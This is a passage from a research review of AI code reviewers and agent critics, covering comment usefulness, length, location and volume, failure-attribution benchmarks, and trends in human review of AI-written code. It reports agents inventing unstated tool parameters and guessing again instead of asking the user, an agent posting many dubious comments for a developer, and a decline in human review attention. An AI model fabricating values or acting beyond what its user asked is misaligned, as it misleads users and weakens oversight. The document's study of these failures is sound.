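With more than 50,000 comments, even a difference too small to matter in practice can be statistically significant. The model as a whole is only slightly better than chance at separating useful comments from the rest. Its AUC is 0.58, which means it would score a randomly chosen useful comment above a randomly chosen unaccepted one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Whether developers accept a comment therefore depends mostly on factors that aren't in the table, such as whether the comment is correct, whether the developer has time, and what the project needs.

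More than four-fifths of the comments came from Copilot, so the results mostly describe Copilot. When Cynthia and colleagues analysed each tool separately, the same properties predicted little for Cursor and Codex, which had too little data to fit the models properly.

The result for code suggestions is the strongest in the table, but it does not show that adding a suggestion would get a weak comment accepted. An AI reviewer can easily write replacement code for a misspelled name or a missing check, but it will struggle to do so for a doubtful design, and developers might ignore a comment about design anyway. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore come from the kind of problem being raised. The effect persists within the functional and evolvability groups, so the kind of problem is less likely to explain all of the benefit. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead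 to Code Changes?*, likewise found that short comments containing code led to changes more often.

Developers often fix the problem without using the suggested code. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if the merged code was closer to the suggestion than to the original. By that standard, developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers'. Of 383 sampled AI suggestions that developers replied to but did not adopt, 28.7% were incorrect or would have broken the code. For another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem differently, so the comment still helped. Another 16.4% were unnecessary, often because the code already handled the problem.

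Length has a much smaller effect. The median useful comment had 356 characters, and the median comment that developers did not accept had 405, a difference of about eight words. Among functional comments, the medians were 480 and 634. If the model used natural logarithms, as is usual, doubling the length of a functional comment would lower a 70% chance of being useful to about 68%. Harder problems may also need longer comments and take more work to fix, in which case shortening the comments would not make developers more likely to act.

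The figures on explanations need the most care to interpret. Comments with an explanation had lower odds of being accepted (odds ratio 0.59), but only 653 comments had none, and those were mostly simple remarks about documentation, layout or naming, which often need no explanation.

Among comments with explanations, those that cited a rule, described a benefit or pointed to an example were useful slightly more often. Those that described a hypothetical scenario or simply stated the issue tended to be useful less often. The number of different types of explanation made little difference: 68.7% of comments with one type were useful, 71.7% with two, 69.3% with three, and 65.0% with four or more. A second type may help a little, but these differences are too small to support a rule about how many to give.

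An explanation can also help a reader reject a comment. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports a study in which software engineers accepted or rejected code changes with a detailed AI explanation, a less detailed one, or none. In 306 written responses, they mainly based their decisions on whether the code was readable and correct. They referred to the AI's recommendation 20 times, always after seeing an explanation, and every response that doubted the AI's reasoning came from the group given the detailed explanation. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that readers need to see a reason before they can dispute it.

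### Why developers complain about wordy comments

A comment's length may barely predict whether developers act on it, but they do notice length. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 53% of developers found AI comments overly wordy or complex at least half the time. Only incompleteness was a more common complaint, at 54%. About a quarter of those surveyed had instructed their AI reviewer to change the length, tone or format of its comments.

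AI comments are long. Those collected by Cynthia and colleagues averaged 790 characters, compared with 190 in an earlier collection of review comments. Zhong and colleagues also found AI comments harder to read than human ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean easier text, comments from AI reviewers averaged about 43 and those from human reviewers between 67 and 73. The scale depends on word and sentence length, and code in a comment can distort it, but the gap is wide.

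Developers usually fix a real bug even when the comment about it is long. A count of resolved threads doesn't include the time they spend reading, although that time is part of the effort of checking in the formula that Trębacz and colleagues proposed. This may be why so many developers complain about length while the statistics show so little effect.

*Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that the telecoms company built from open models such as Code Llama. The tool gave the model the changed lines and the function around them. Eight experienced developers judged its reviews of ten Java methods. Although the instructions had asked for fewer than 50 words and only things to improve, the developers found some reviews too wordy and others irrelevant or completely wrong, with mistakes such as incorrect variable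 types.

In a second test, nine developers used the tool in their daily work for fifteen days. Four said that unsatisfactory reviews sometimes just explained the code, three that they focused on irrelevant areas, and two that they were factually incorrect. Four said that the tool had saved them time. These surveys were very small and the models are now old, so they are weak evidence of how often current reviewers make such mistakes. The main complaint is still relevant, because even a short, clear and accurate description can be useless to the developer who wrote the code.

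### Rewriting a vague comment

Some comments are long because they avoid making a claim. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) examined 269 comments by ChatGPT that matched nothing a human reviewer had raised. Of these, 86 were generic: 44 asked whether the change needed anything else, 34 asked the author to double-check it, and 8 summarised it. An AI reviewer could do all three in one comment on the shop's new `average_rating` function:

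> This change refactors `average_rating` to use Python's built-in `sum` and `len`, which makes the code more concise and readable. It may be worth checking the edge cases, since refactoring can sometimes subtly change behaviour, and certain inputs could cause runtime errors depending on how other parts of the application call this function. It may also be worth adding validation, making sure the tests cover these cases, and checking whether anything else needs to change.

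This comment contains nothing false, but its first sentence only describes the author's own change. The next two hint at the division by zero without identifying it, and the rest is a request for work that may not be necessary. An author who takes the comment seriously has to review the function again to find out what it means.

A better version fits in two sentences:

> `len(ratings)` is 0 for a product with no ratings, so this line raises `ZeroDivisionError` and the product page fails. Returning `None`, as the old code did, would prevent this.

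It can also include a code suggestion that replaces the line:

```
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings) if ratings else None
```

The first sentence gives the reason by identifying the input that causes the problem and the result, so the author can confirm the claim by calling the function with an empty list. The second sentence gives the fix and points to the old code as a precedent. The model comment in GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* also gives a reason and a fix. It warns that a program could repeat a request forever if a server returns a "too busy" response without a wait time, and it suggests limiting the number of attempts and pausing between them.

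The new comment uses a scenario and an issue as its explanation, two types that did slightly worse than average in the data from Cynthia and colleagues. They still suit this comment because the natural way to justify a warning about a crash is to describe when the crash happens, whereas a reviewer can justify a naming change by citing the team's rule.

Shortening the original to "Please double-check the edge cases" would have left the author with the same work. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026) had a language model rewrite human review comments to be clearer, more concise and more polite while preserving their meaning. Models trained on the rewritten comments became better at writing reviews and at making the changes that reviewers requested. Such rewriting can remove padding and repair confusing sentences, but it could not have made the vague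 comment specific. That comment never mentions an empty list, and the reviewer has to go back to the code to add that fact.

A specific comment is also easier to reject when it is wrong. Suppose the shop's developer removed the check on purpose because the product page now calls the function only for products with ratings. They could answer the short comment in one sentence because it states the assumption that no longer holds. To answer the vague comment, they would have to guess which edge case the reviewer had in mind.

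## Location: why a comment should point to the exact place

The rewritten comment about `len(ratings)` can be short because the AI reviewer attached it to the line it describes. If the reviewer had posted the same two sentences in the pull request's general conversation, the author would first have to work out which file and function they were about.

AI reviewers attach comments to the whole pull request, to a file, or to a hunk. Suppose the shop's pull request changes six files, and the file containing `average_rating` has four hunks. If a comment is attached to the whole pull request, the author has to find the file, the hunk and then the line. If it is attached to the file, the author still has to work out which of the four hunks it refers to. Attaching it to the hunk removes nearly all of the searching, because the review tool displays the code directly above the comment.

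File-level comments can be hard to use because they may appear under unrelated code. ChatGPT-CodeReview, a popular file-level tool, puts all its remarks about a file into one comment and attaches it to the end of the file's last hunk.

Some problems aren't in any particular line. If a pull request mixes two unrelated features, for example, a comment on the whole pull request makes more sense.

### Sixteen tools on GitHub

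In January 2025, Sun and colleagues picked the 16 most popular AI review tools that run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation platform. Six comment on whole pull requests, four on files and six on hunks. They found 178 projects that had set up one of these tools and had at least 50 pull requests, and collected the 22,326 comments the tools had posted there. File-level tools wrote 19,973 of them, hunk-level tools 2,145, and pull-request-level tools only 208.

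To find out which comments led to changes, the researchers kept only English comments that started a thread in a merged pull request. They left out the pull-request-level tools, which posted few comments and worked very differently from human reviewers. This left 4,486 comments from four tools. For comparison, they added 1,166 comments that people wrote in the same projects and period.

They first checked whether each comment contained a specific suggestion that someone could act on. Praise, summaries of the code, and advice such as "Suggest to test thoroughly" failed this test. For the comments that passed, they compared the reviewed version of the file with the merged version to see whether the code's author had carried out all, some or none of the suggestions. A comment counted as addressed if the author had completely carried out at least one suggestion.

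People labelled 150 comments in this way, and the researchers tested several language models against those labels. The best combination, GPT-4.1 for the first stage and o3-mini for the second, separated addressed comments from the rest with 91.5% accuracy, so the researchers used it to label the full set. The method misses any fix that an author made in a different file.

| Reviewer | Level | Comments | No specific suggestion | Addressed, of all comments | Addressed, of specific comments |
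|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | File | 2,831 | 40.4% | 4.2% | 7% |
| code-review-gpt | File | 773 | 19.7% | 0.9% | 1% |
| ai-pr-reviewer | Hunk | 713 | 22.9% | 19.2% | 26% |
| ai-codereviewer | Hunk | 169 | 5.9% | 6.5% | 7% |
| People | Inline | 1,166 | 19.6% | 60.0% | 79% |

Authors addressed 6.5–19.2% of comments from hunk-level tools, 0.9–4.2% of those from file-level tools, and 60% of those from people. These are shares of all comments, although the paper's discussion section mistakenly describes them as shares of valid comments. The table's last column is calculated from the study's counts and excludes vague comments and those with an unclear outcome.

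The researchers read only 30 of the 208 pull-request-level comments and found one that an author had partly addressed. That comment proposed a specific performance improvement and included the code for it.

### Other differences between the tools

Most of the gap between hunk-level and file-level tools comes from ai-pr-reviewer, an open-source tool from the makers of CodeRabbit. Among specific comments, the other hunk-level tool did no better than ChatGPT-CodeReview, at about 7% each.

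ai-pr-reviewer differed from ChatGPT-CodeReview in more than comment location. Its instructions to the model are over 400 words long and include one to avoid generalities. ChatGPT-CodeReview's default instructions are to review briefly, with any bug risks or improvements welcome. ai-pr-reviewer also gave the model the pull request's title and description and a summary of the changes, while ChatGPT-CodeReview supplied only the diff. Sun and colleagues often saw tools with so little context post remarks like "Without more context, it is difficult to provide further suggestions".

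The tools also ran on different models. Nearly all of ai-pr-reviewer's specific comments came from GPT-4 models, but most of ChatGPT-CodeReview's came from older GPT-3.5 models. When projects ran ChatGPT-CodeReview with a GPT-4 model, authors addressed 16.4% of its specific comments, compared with 5.5% with GPT-3.5. With GPT-4, this file-level tool did better than the hunk-level ai-codereviewer, which used GPT-4 models throughout and reached 7.1%. Both generations of models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current tools.

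The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of location. To do that, someone would have to post the same comments at different levels and see how authors respond.

Exact locations are still useful in practice because they save the reader work. The formula from Trębacz and colleagues includes time spent searching for the code in the effort of checking a comment. If the search takes three minutes, the warning about the empty list is still well worth reading because it may save two hours, but a suggestion to rename a variable may no longer be. By this reasoning, location matters most for minor comments.

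An exact location also helps an author argue with a comment. In one thread about a test of code that thins out a series of measurements, ai-pr-reviewer suggested checking that the first and last timestamps stayed exactly the same. An experienced developer replied that rounding would make such a check fail. The tool then proposed allowing a difference of up to 0.02 seconds, and the developer adopted that version. Sun and colleagues credit this result to the comment's location, the suggested code, and the chance to reply.

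### Code, triggers and the author's experience

Among specific comments with a clear outcome in the same study, code authors addressed 23.2% of AI comments that were mostly code and 4.2% of those with no code. For human comments, the figures were 89.9% and 71.2%. Code in a comment offers a ready fix, and it may also make up for a vague location, because the author can search the file for it.

Some projects ran their AI reviewer only on request, for example when a developer added a label to the pull request. Authors addressed 12.8% of the comments that ChatGPT-CodeReview wrote on request and 6.8% of those it wrote automatically. For code-review-gpt the difference was larger, at 22.2% and 0.5%, but the first figure is only four of 18 comments. Across all four tools, the rates were 14.4% and 9.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Developers who ask for a review may also be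 more willing to act on it, so running the same tool on request would not necessarily improve its comments.

The author's experience made a bigger difference. Authors with at most 124 earlier commits in the project addressed about 16% of AI comments, while those with more than 1,013 addressed 3.3%. Experienced authors may make fewer mistakes that an AI reviewer can find, or may have more reasons for writing the code as they did. Their projects may also have used weaker tools. Human reviewers made 79% of their comments on code by the less experienced authors, whereas the AI reviewers commented regardless of who wrote the code.

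### When a failure appears far from its cause

The deleted check and the line that crashes are in the same hunk of the shop's diff, but in an agent's trajectory, a mistake and its first visible effect can be many steps apart. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to build a website inside an existing Git repository, a folder whose history the version-control program Git records.

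| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 | The agent tried to move into the repository's folder. The command printed nothing, and the agent stayed in `/app`. |
| 6 | Still assuming that it was in the repository, the agent committed itself to working in `/app`. |
| 7–22 | The agent wrote every page of the site there without seeing an error. |
| 23 | The agent tried to record its work, and Git replied that `/app` was not a repository. |

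A critic could correctly comment on step 23 that the Git command had failed. An agent that received only this comment might create a new repository in `/app`, which would remove the error message but leave the site in the wrong place. A comment on step 2 would identify the false assumption, and the agent could check that assumption by printing the current folder.

Zhao and colleagues examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents built on seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model drafted labels for each run, and two people checked them. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7. By about step 12, the median run had reached a point from which the agent never recovered, but the first visible sign of trouble came only at about step 16.

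Wrong diagnoses wasted many steps. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent noticed that something was wrong but mostly tried to repair the wrong problem. Those runs accounted for 39% of all steps agents took after recovery had become impossible.

The faulty step can look reasonable on its own. The most common cause, in 30.7% of the failures, was that the agent acted on an unchecked assumption. The researchers also had a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge from the beginning of each run whether it was already beyond recovery. It caught 18.2% of the unrecoverable runs when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. A critic of agents, like a code reviewer, needs a description of what the work was supposed to achieve.

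### How well models find the faulty step

Several benchmarks now test whether a model can read a failed run and identify the step that caused the failure. The table gives the best exact-step scores on three of them. Scores for the first two come from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), and those for the third come from *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | Failed runs tested | Average steps per run | Origin of the errors | Exact step found |
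|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | 22.2 | Made by the agents | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text only | 300 | 7.5 | Inserted by researchers | 80.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 156.3 | Made by the agents | 24.1% |

The average for Who&When Pro covers the whole benchmark, not just the 300 runs. The benchmarks also divide runs into steps differently, so the lengths are only roughly comparable.

The DeFA method first works out which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then lists suspicious steps and traces where each problem came from and what it affected. In one run, agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved the correct table at step 12, but at step 16 another agent replaced the tenth film, *Demon Slayer*, with the eleventh. As a result, the answer at step 19 was five films instead of six. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of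 the error.

Tracing these links seems to improve accuracy. When Deng and colleagues removed the links from the final decision but kept the same candidate steps, accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. A model that read the whole log at once found the exact step only 17.9% of the time. But the full method was only 17.2% accurate on runs of 33 to 130 steps.

Most runs in LongRCA Bench are longer than that. They cover tasks including programming, travel planning and web tasks, and the median run continued for 48 steps after the error that caused the failure. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best existing method that Zhang and colleagues tested found the exact step of the error in 13.2% of the runs, and their own method found it in 24.1%. Stronger models helped somewhat. On a sample of 200 runs, the new method reached 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3.

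High scores on the shorter benchmarks warrant some caution. *Who&When Pro* replayed successful runs up to a certain step and then inserted an error, so the correct answer for each run was known. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in two of the agent systems, the text of a single step reveals the answer. A model might recognise the inserted text without tracing how the failure happened.

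A reviewer can also guess where a failure occurred without reading anything. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) includes a set of retail tasks where many failures come from something the agent left undone. On this set, always naming the last step is right 96% of the time.

People often disagree about the faulty step too. When two annotators labelled the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step in 40.3% of cases, and their answers were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Experts settled these disagreements before anyone scored the models, so a model can lose points for an answer that a careful person also gave. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this by scoring a ranked list of steps, including those with less agreement.

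A comment that points a few steps away from the error can still help a person, who will probably read the surrounding steps. On Who&When, DeFA came within three steps of the correct one in 71.7% of the runs. But on LongRCA Bench, the best method came within five steps in only 37.4%, so its comments would usually point the reader to the wrong part of the run.

### Telling an agent which value is wrong

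Better diagnoses can help agents with later tasks. Deng and colleagues added DeFA to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. On 100 spreadsheet tasks, agents scored 6 to 15 percentage points higher with instructions based on DeFA's diagnoses than with instructions based on Trace2Skill's own. DeFA changed the explanations as well as the locations, so the gain could come from either.

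Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, tested the effect of location more directly. Agents running on small models had to fill in several parameters of a single tool call, such as the destination and date for a flight booking. A language model played a user who left out some of the details and supplied them only if the agent asked. The agents often made up the missing values.

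A critic attached to the agent's own model checked each call before it ran. If it detected a value that the user had neither given nor implied, the system blocked the call and sent the agent an error message. In one group of runs, the agent received a generic message that attributed the block to a hallucination. In a second group, it received a specific message that also named the invented parameter, such as `date`. A third group had no critic. The table shows the results on 500 tasks similar to those in the critic's training data.

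| Result | No feedback | Generic | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 16.4% | 20.3% | 22.1% |
| Submitted values that were correct | 49.7% | 66.1% | 69.8% |
| Required values that the agent supplied | 54.8% | 41.9% | 54.4% |
| Correct calls wrongly blocked | – | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Recovery after a block | – | 23.9% | 37.0% |

Blocking bad calls, even with a generic message, produced most of the improvement in completed tasks. Naming the parameter added 1.8 percentage points, which is no larger than the uncertainty in each figure. The specific message had a clearer advantage in the other results. Agents often could not work out what to correct from the generic message, so they supplied fewer of the required values. When the message was specific, they supplied nearly as many as agents that had no critic, and more of the values were correct.

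Both versions used the same critic, so wrongly blocked calls probably fell because the message changed what the agents did next. After a generic warning, the agents often guessed again or changed a different parameter, and these retries gave the critic more chances to make a mistake.

The benefit was weaker on 200 tasks with unfamiliar tools. Agents completed only about 2% of them with either message or with none. The specific message raised the recovery rate from 20.0% to 29.3%, but wrongly blocked calls fell only from 15.9% to 13.2%, a drop within the margin of error. Only 27% of the failed runs contained an invented value or a wrong choice of tool. Most of the others failed in ways the critic was not built to catch, such as malformed calls.

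Even when a comment points to the exact location of a problem, an agent may not know how to fix it. In one example, a user asked for an alarm for a morning workout without giving a time, and the agent chose 6:00. The system blocked the call and flagged the invented time, but the agent tried 7:00 instead of asking the user. In another, the system flagged the date, time and length of a meeting. The agent asked about the date and time but guessed the length again, and after a second block it told the user that it was having trouble with the calendar.

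The specific message also depended on an accurate critic, which identified the exact parameters more than 80% of the time on tasks like those in its training data. Models find the exact faulty step in fewer than a third of the long LongRCA runs, so a similar message there could often point to the wrong step. An agent that trusted it might spend its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, which was already the most damaging habit of the agents that Zhao and colleagues studied.

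## How the number of comments affects attention

An author may miss a correct, short and precisely placed review comment if it is one of thirty. Extra comments take time to read, and after too many poor ones, people may stop reading that reviewer's comments at all. Comments also draw readers' attention to the lines they mention, possibly away from the rest of the change.

The formula from Trębacz and colleagues values each comment separately, so it counts only the time spent reading and checking comments. With the earlier invented figures, nine remarks about typos would waste 4.5 minutes, which is little compared with a warning worth 105 minutes. But if the longer list also makes the author more likely to skip the whole review, by more than about 4 percentage points, the expected loss from missing the warning is greater than the time wasted on the typos.

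### How static checkers lost their readers

Developers ignored automated warnings long before AI reviewers existed. *Understanding Static Code Warnings* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research in which developers would not have acted on 35% to 91% of static checkers' warnings. According to *Static Analysis Deployment Pitfalls* (2022), rejecting a false positive takes little time but meets disproportionate resistance from developers, so the lost time may not be the main problem. The paper advises companies to keep expectations low so that developers continue to read warnings after seeing some false ones. It argues that even a checker with a very high false positive rate can be a cheaper way to find bugs than testing.

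Google found it hard to keep developers reading automated warnings. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes three failed attempts to introduce FindBugs, a Java checker. In 2006 the company began running it every night and listing the results on a dashboard. Few engineers looked at it, because it was outside their usual workflow and they had to separate new warnings from old ones. A small team then started filing bug reports for the most important warnings. During one week in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings. Of these warnings, 44% led to a bug report, but only 16% were fixed. Many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix.

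In Google's third attempt, FindBugs posted its warnings as comments during code review. Google stopped this in 2011, partly because "effective false positives" had made developers lose confidence in the tool. Google uses this term for any warning after which the developer takes no positive action, even a correct one that the developer misunderstands and ignores. Google doesn't count a mistaken warning that prompts a worthwhile clean-up.

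Google's later system, Tricorder, has stricter rules. A check that stops a program from compiling must produce no effective false positives, but up to 10% of the comments a check makes during code review may be effective false positives, because authors expect to judge that feedback. Developers can click "Not useful" on a comment, and reviewers can click "Please fix". If "Not useful" clicks exceed 10% of the other clicks, the Tricorder team switches the check off until its makers improve it.

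In January 2018, people clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times. These figures probably understate the noise, because developers who ignore a comment click neither button. They also don't show at what point developers stop trusting a checker. The 10% limit is a company rule, and developers might start ignoring a checker at 5% or at 30%.

Facebook's experience shows that developers can ignore a tool even when it reports few problems and most of them are real. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes how the company introduced Infer, which checks code for problems such as crashes. At first Infer ran every night on the whole Android app, and its makers assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers best placed to fix them. They believed that fewer than 20% were false positives, but developers fixed almost none. When Infer commented on new changes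 during code review, developers fixed over 70% of the issues, although the false positive rate was the same.

The developers explained that a report about old code forced them to drop their current problem and recall another one, whereas during code review they were already thinking about the change. They added that the nightly reports were often irrelevant to the person who received them. Google's paper *Tricorder: Building a Program Analysis Ecosystem* also warns that any interruption by a tool pulls a developer away from their main task.

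Facebook did not run a controlled experiment, and the two versions of Infer reported different issues, because the later one normally showed only problems that a change had introduced. Still, the fix rate rose so sharply that timing and relevance probably explain much of the increase. The number of reports doesn't explain the earlier lack of response, since 20 or 30 reports are not many to divide among developers.

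*BITSAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest claim that too many comments put developers off reading them. It reports that developers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, tended to ignore review comments entirely when there were many, because they did not want to spend time working out which were good. It also reports that inaccurate comments early on badly damaged trust, so the company put precision before recall and added a filter.

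This is an observation, not an experimental result. Sun, Xu and colleagues say it comes from "analysis and user studies" but give no figures for how many comments developers saw or how many they ignored. Changes that attract many comments may also be large or rushed, and the developers who wrote them might have ignored a short review too.

### What reviewers do when they start from an AI review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes a controlled experiment on how giving reviewers a ready-made review changes their work. The researchers recruited 29 developers with a median of ten years' programming experience and analysed 72 of their reviews. The developers reviewed six small programs, including a to-do list and a maze generator, each written in both Java and Python. The researchers planted 48 issues across these twelve versions, avoiding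 obvious problems such as crashes. Most of the issues concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, and the rest were functional defects.

Each developer reviewed up to three programs under different conditions, and each condition provided 24 of the reviews:

- **Manual:** the developer started with nothing.
- **GPT-4:** the developer started with a review that GPT-4 had written.
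- **Complete:** the developer started with a review that correctly described every planted issue. The researchers wrote it themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developer that it was automatic.

Developers could keep, edit or delete the supplied comments and add their own. The table gives averages per review unless it says otherwise.

| Result | Manual | GPT-4 | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
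| Issues in the supplied review | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines covered by all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time, mean | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Total time, median | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
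| Developer's confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

On average, developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 reported. (The table's figures give 81%, so the 89% is presumably an average of the per-review percentages.) The developers therefore considered most of GPT-4's comments valid, but the comments did not help them find more of the planted issues. GPT-4's reviews contained an average of 42% of those issues, and developers who started from them finished with a median of 50%, the same as developers who started without a review.

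The additional issues were mostly minor. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues people found by hand averaged 1.8, and the other issues from GPT-4 averaged 1.6. The two raters agreed only modestly, so the gap between 1.8 and 1.6 means little. One GPT-4 comment that both rated as minor described a method's logic as sound but suggested adding explanations to code that was already fairly clear. GPT-4 missed a serious bug in which a program converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

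Developers with a supplied review also tended to stay near the places it mentioned. Individual developers commented on about the same number of lines in every condition, but those who worked manually chose different places from one another. Together they covered 484 lines, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's reviews. On one Java program, three manual reviewers reported eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, while three reviewers who started from GPT-4's review reported only three. A team that asks two people to review a change hopes that one will notice what the other misses, and loses some of this benefit if both start from the same AI review.

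Neither kind of supplied review saved time. Developers still had to read the complete review and check it against the code, even though it had no false positives and missed none of the planted issues. In that condition, they spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes in the manual condition. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings because of measurement errors, so the experiment doesn't establish that AI reviews slow people down.

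Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few participants to detect real effects. The programs had at most 528 lines, and GPT-4 is an old model. The complete review partly addresses the concern about the model's age, because its comments were as good as the researchers could make them. However, the developers had no time to learn how far they could trust the reviews. People who have used an accurate reviewer for months might check less and finish sooner, but they might also look at even less of the other code.

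The researchers suggest showing the AI review only after the human reviewer has written their own comments. This would preserve the variety in what people notice, but it also wouldn't save time, and it could remove a benefit. In an earlier experiment with 85 participants, which Tufano and colleagues cite, existing comments helped reviewers notice certain kinds of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. Another experiment they cite, with 106 participants, found that reviewers were more likely to spot bugs in the files they saw first, so the order of a tool's comments may matter as well as their number.

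### How often developers see too many comments

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and then surveyed 2,590. Only 963 to 1,214 of the survey respondents answered each question about problems with AI comments. Each percentage is the share of people who encountered a problem at least half the time, not a share of comments. The remaining people may still have seen the problem sometimes.

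Among developers, 39% frequently saw too many AI comments, fewer than the 53% who complained of wordiness. Only 16% frequently saw duplicate comments. The AI frequently repeated mistakes for 28%, and 17% saw this even after giving it instructions to prevent them. Repetition therefore seems a less common complaint than length or number, but it may be more annoying when a developer has already tried to stop it.

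The interviews show how a noisy tool can lead people to ignore its comments. One developer said that people would ignore their team's review bot because its first versions had been "super noisy". Another let an AI reviewer post automatically until colleagues complained, and now runs it privately and filters its comments before sharing any. A third was embarrassed when an agent acting on their behalf posted many comments on a colleague's pull request that may or may not have been legitimate. This developer now has the AI present its findings one at a time, because they found scrolling through 15 at once intolerable.

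However, most developers do not seem to have given up on AI review comments. Only 4% of respondents said they mostly ignored AI comments on pull requests they were reviewing, while 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones. These answers describe reviewers, and pull request authors may give up sooner. Eleven percent of respondents had scaled back AI review in response to complaints or had seen others do so.

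Developers were also more positive about speed than Tufano's experiment would suggest, with 68% saying AI had made their reviewing faster and 11% saying it had made it slower. The survey covers newer models and more varied uses, such as asking an AI to explain a change. But people can misjudge how long their work takes. Those who used AI for review also reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who did not. Newman and colleagues think the workload may have led these developers to adopt AI, rather than AI adding to their workload.

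### Human reviewers write fewer comments per line

Human reviewers now leave fewer comments per line of changed code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) counted inline comments by human reviewers per thousand changed lines in open-source projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. They included only merged pull requests that someone other than the author had reviewed. The rate was about four in early 2024. By June 2026 it had fallen to 36% of that level for pull requests with detectable AI use, and to 46% for the others.

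The total number of comments people write may not have fallen. Over roughly the same period, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted rose to 2.83 times its earlier level. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different groups, but it suggests that much of the decline could come from the growth in code. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which people rarely comment on.

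The share of pull requests without detectable AI use that received a human review stayed at about 80%. Bodkin and colleagues interpret the falling comment rate as a sign of reduced attention, which is plausible if each reviewer has more to read, but they did not test whether AI comments caused the decline. A human reviewer might not comment because an AI reviewer has already raised the problem, because the code has fewer small mistakes, or because there is no time to look closely.

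Evidence for a steady decline in oversight is mixed. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal and colleagues report that over half of merged pull requests by agents received no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, this share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for pull requests by people. However, an earlier study they cite found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. One comparison in Agarwal and colleagues' own data also reverses depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer. Practitioners often blame a heavy review load for shallow, unmotivated reviewing, but Agarwal and colleagues did not test this.

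### Whether noisy comments lead to abandoned pull requests

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) links noisy comments to a more serious outcome. Among pull requests written by coding agents, it compares those that received comments only from review bots with those that received comments only from people. It excludes pull requests that a reviewer had formally approved or sent back for changes.

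| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only bots | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| More bots than people | 117 | 63.2% | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| Equal numbers | 604 | 61.1% | 21.2% | 17.7% |
| More people than bots | 278 | 68.0% | 14.7% | 17.3% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

To explain the low merge rate in the first row, the researchers examined the 98 pull requests in it that developers had closed without merging. They searched the bots' comments for keywords about serious problems, such as crashes and security flaws, and important ones, such as poor architecture or performance. In 59 of the 98 pull requests (60.2%), comments with these keywords, which they counted as "signal", made up 30% or less of the total. They conclude that noise contributes substantially to abandonment, although they acknowledge in their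 limitations section that correlation does not imply causation.

The researchers measured signal only in closed pull requests, so the data do not establish a correlation between noise and abandonment. If 60% of the 127 merged pull requests had equally low ratios, noise would be unrelated to the outcome. Checking this would require scoring the comments on merged pull requests in the same way.

The table also contains evidence against their explanation. When bots outnumbered people, developers closed only 14.5% of pull requests without merging, compared with 21.6% when only people commented. If noisy bots were driving authors away, the first figure should have been higher than the second. A simpler explanation for the table's first row is that nobody cared enough about some of those pull requests to review them. Bots comment on everything, so an unwanted change can easily get only bot comments.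 Maintainers may also have closed some of the changes because they were bad, in which case the review process worked.

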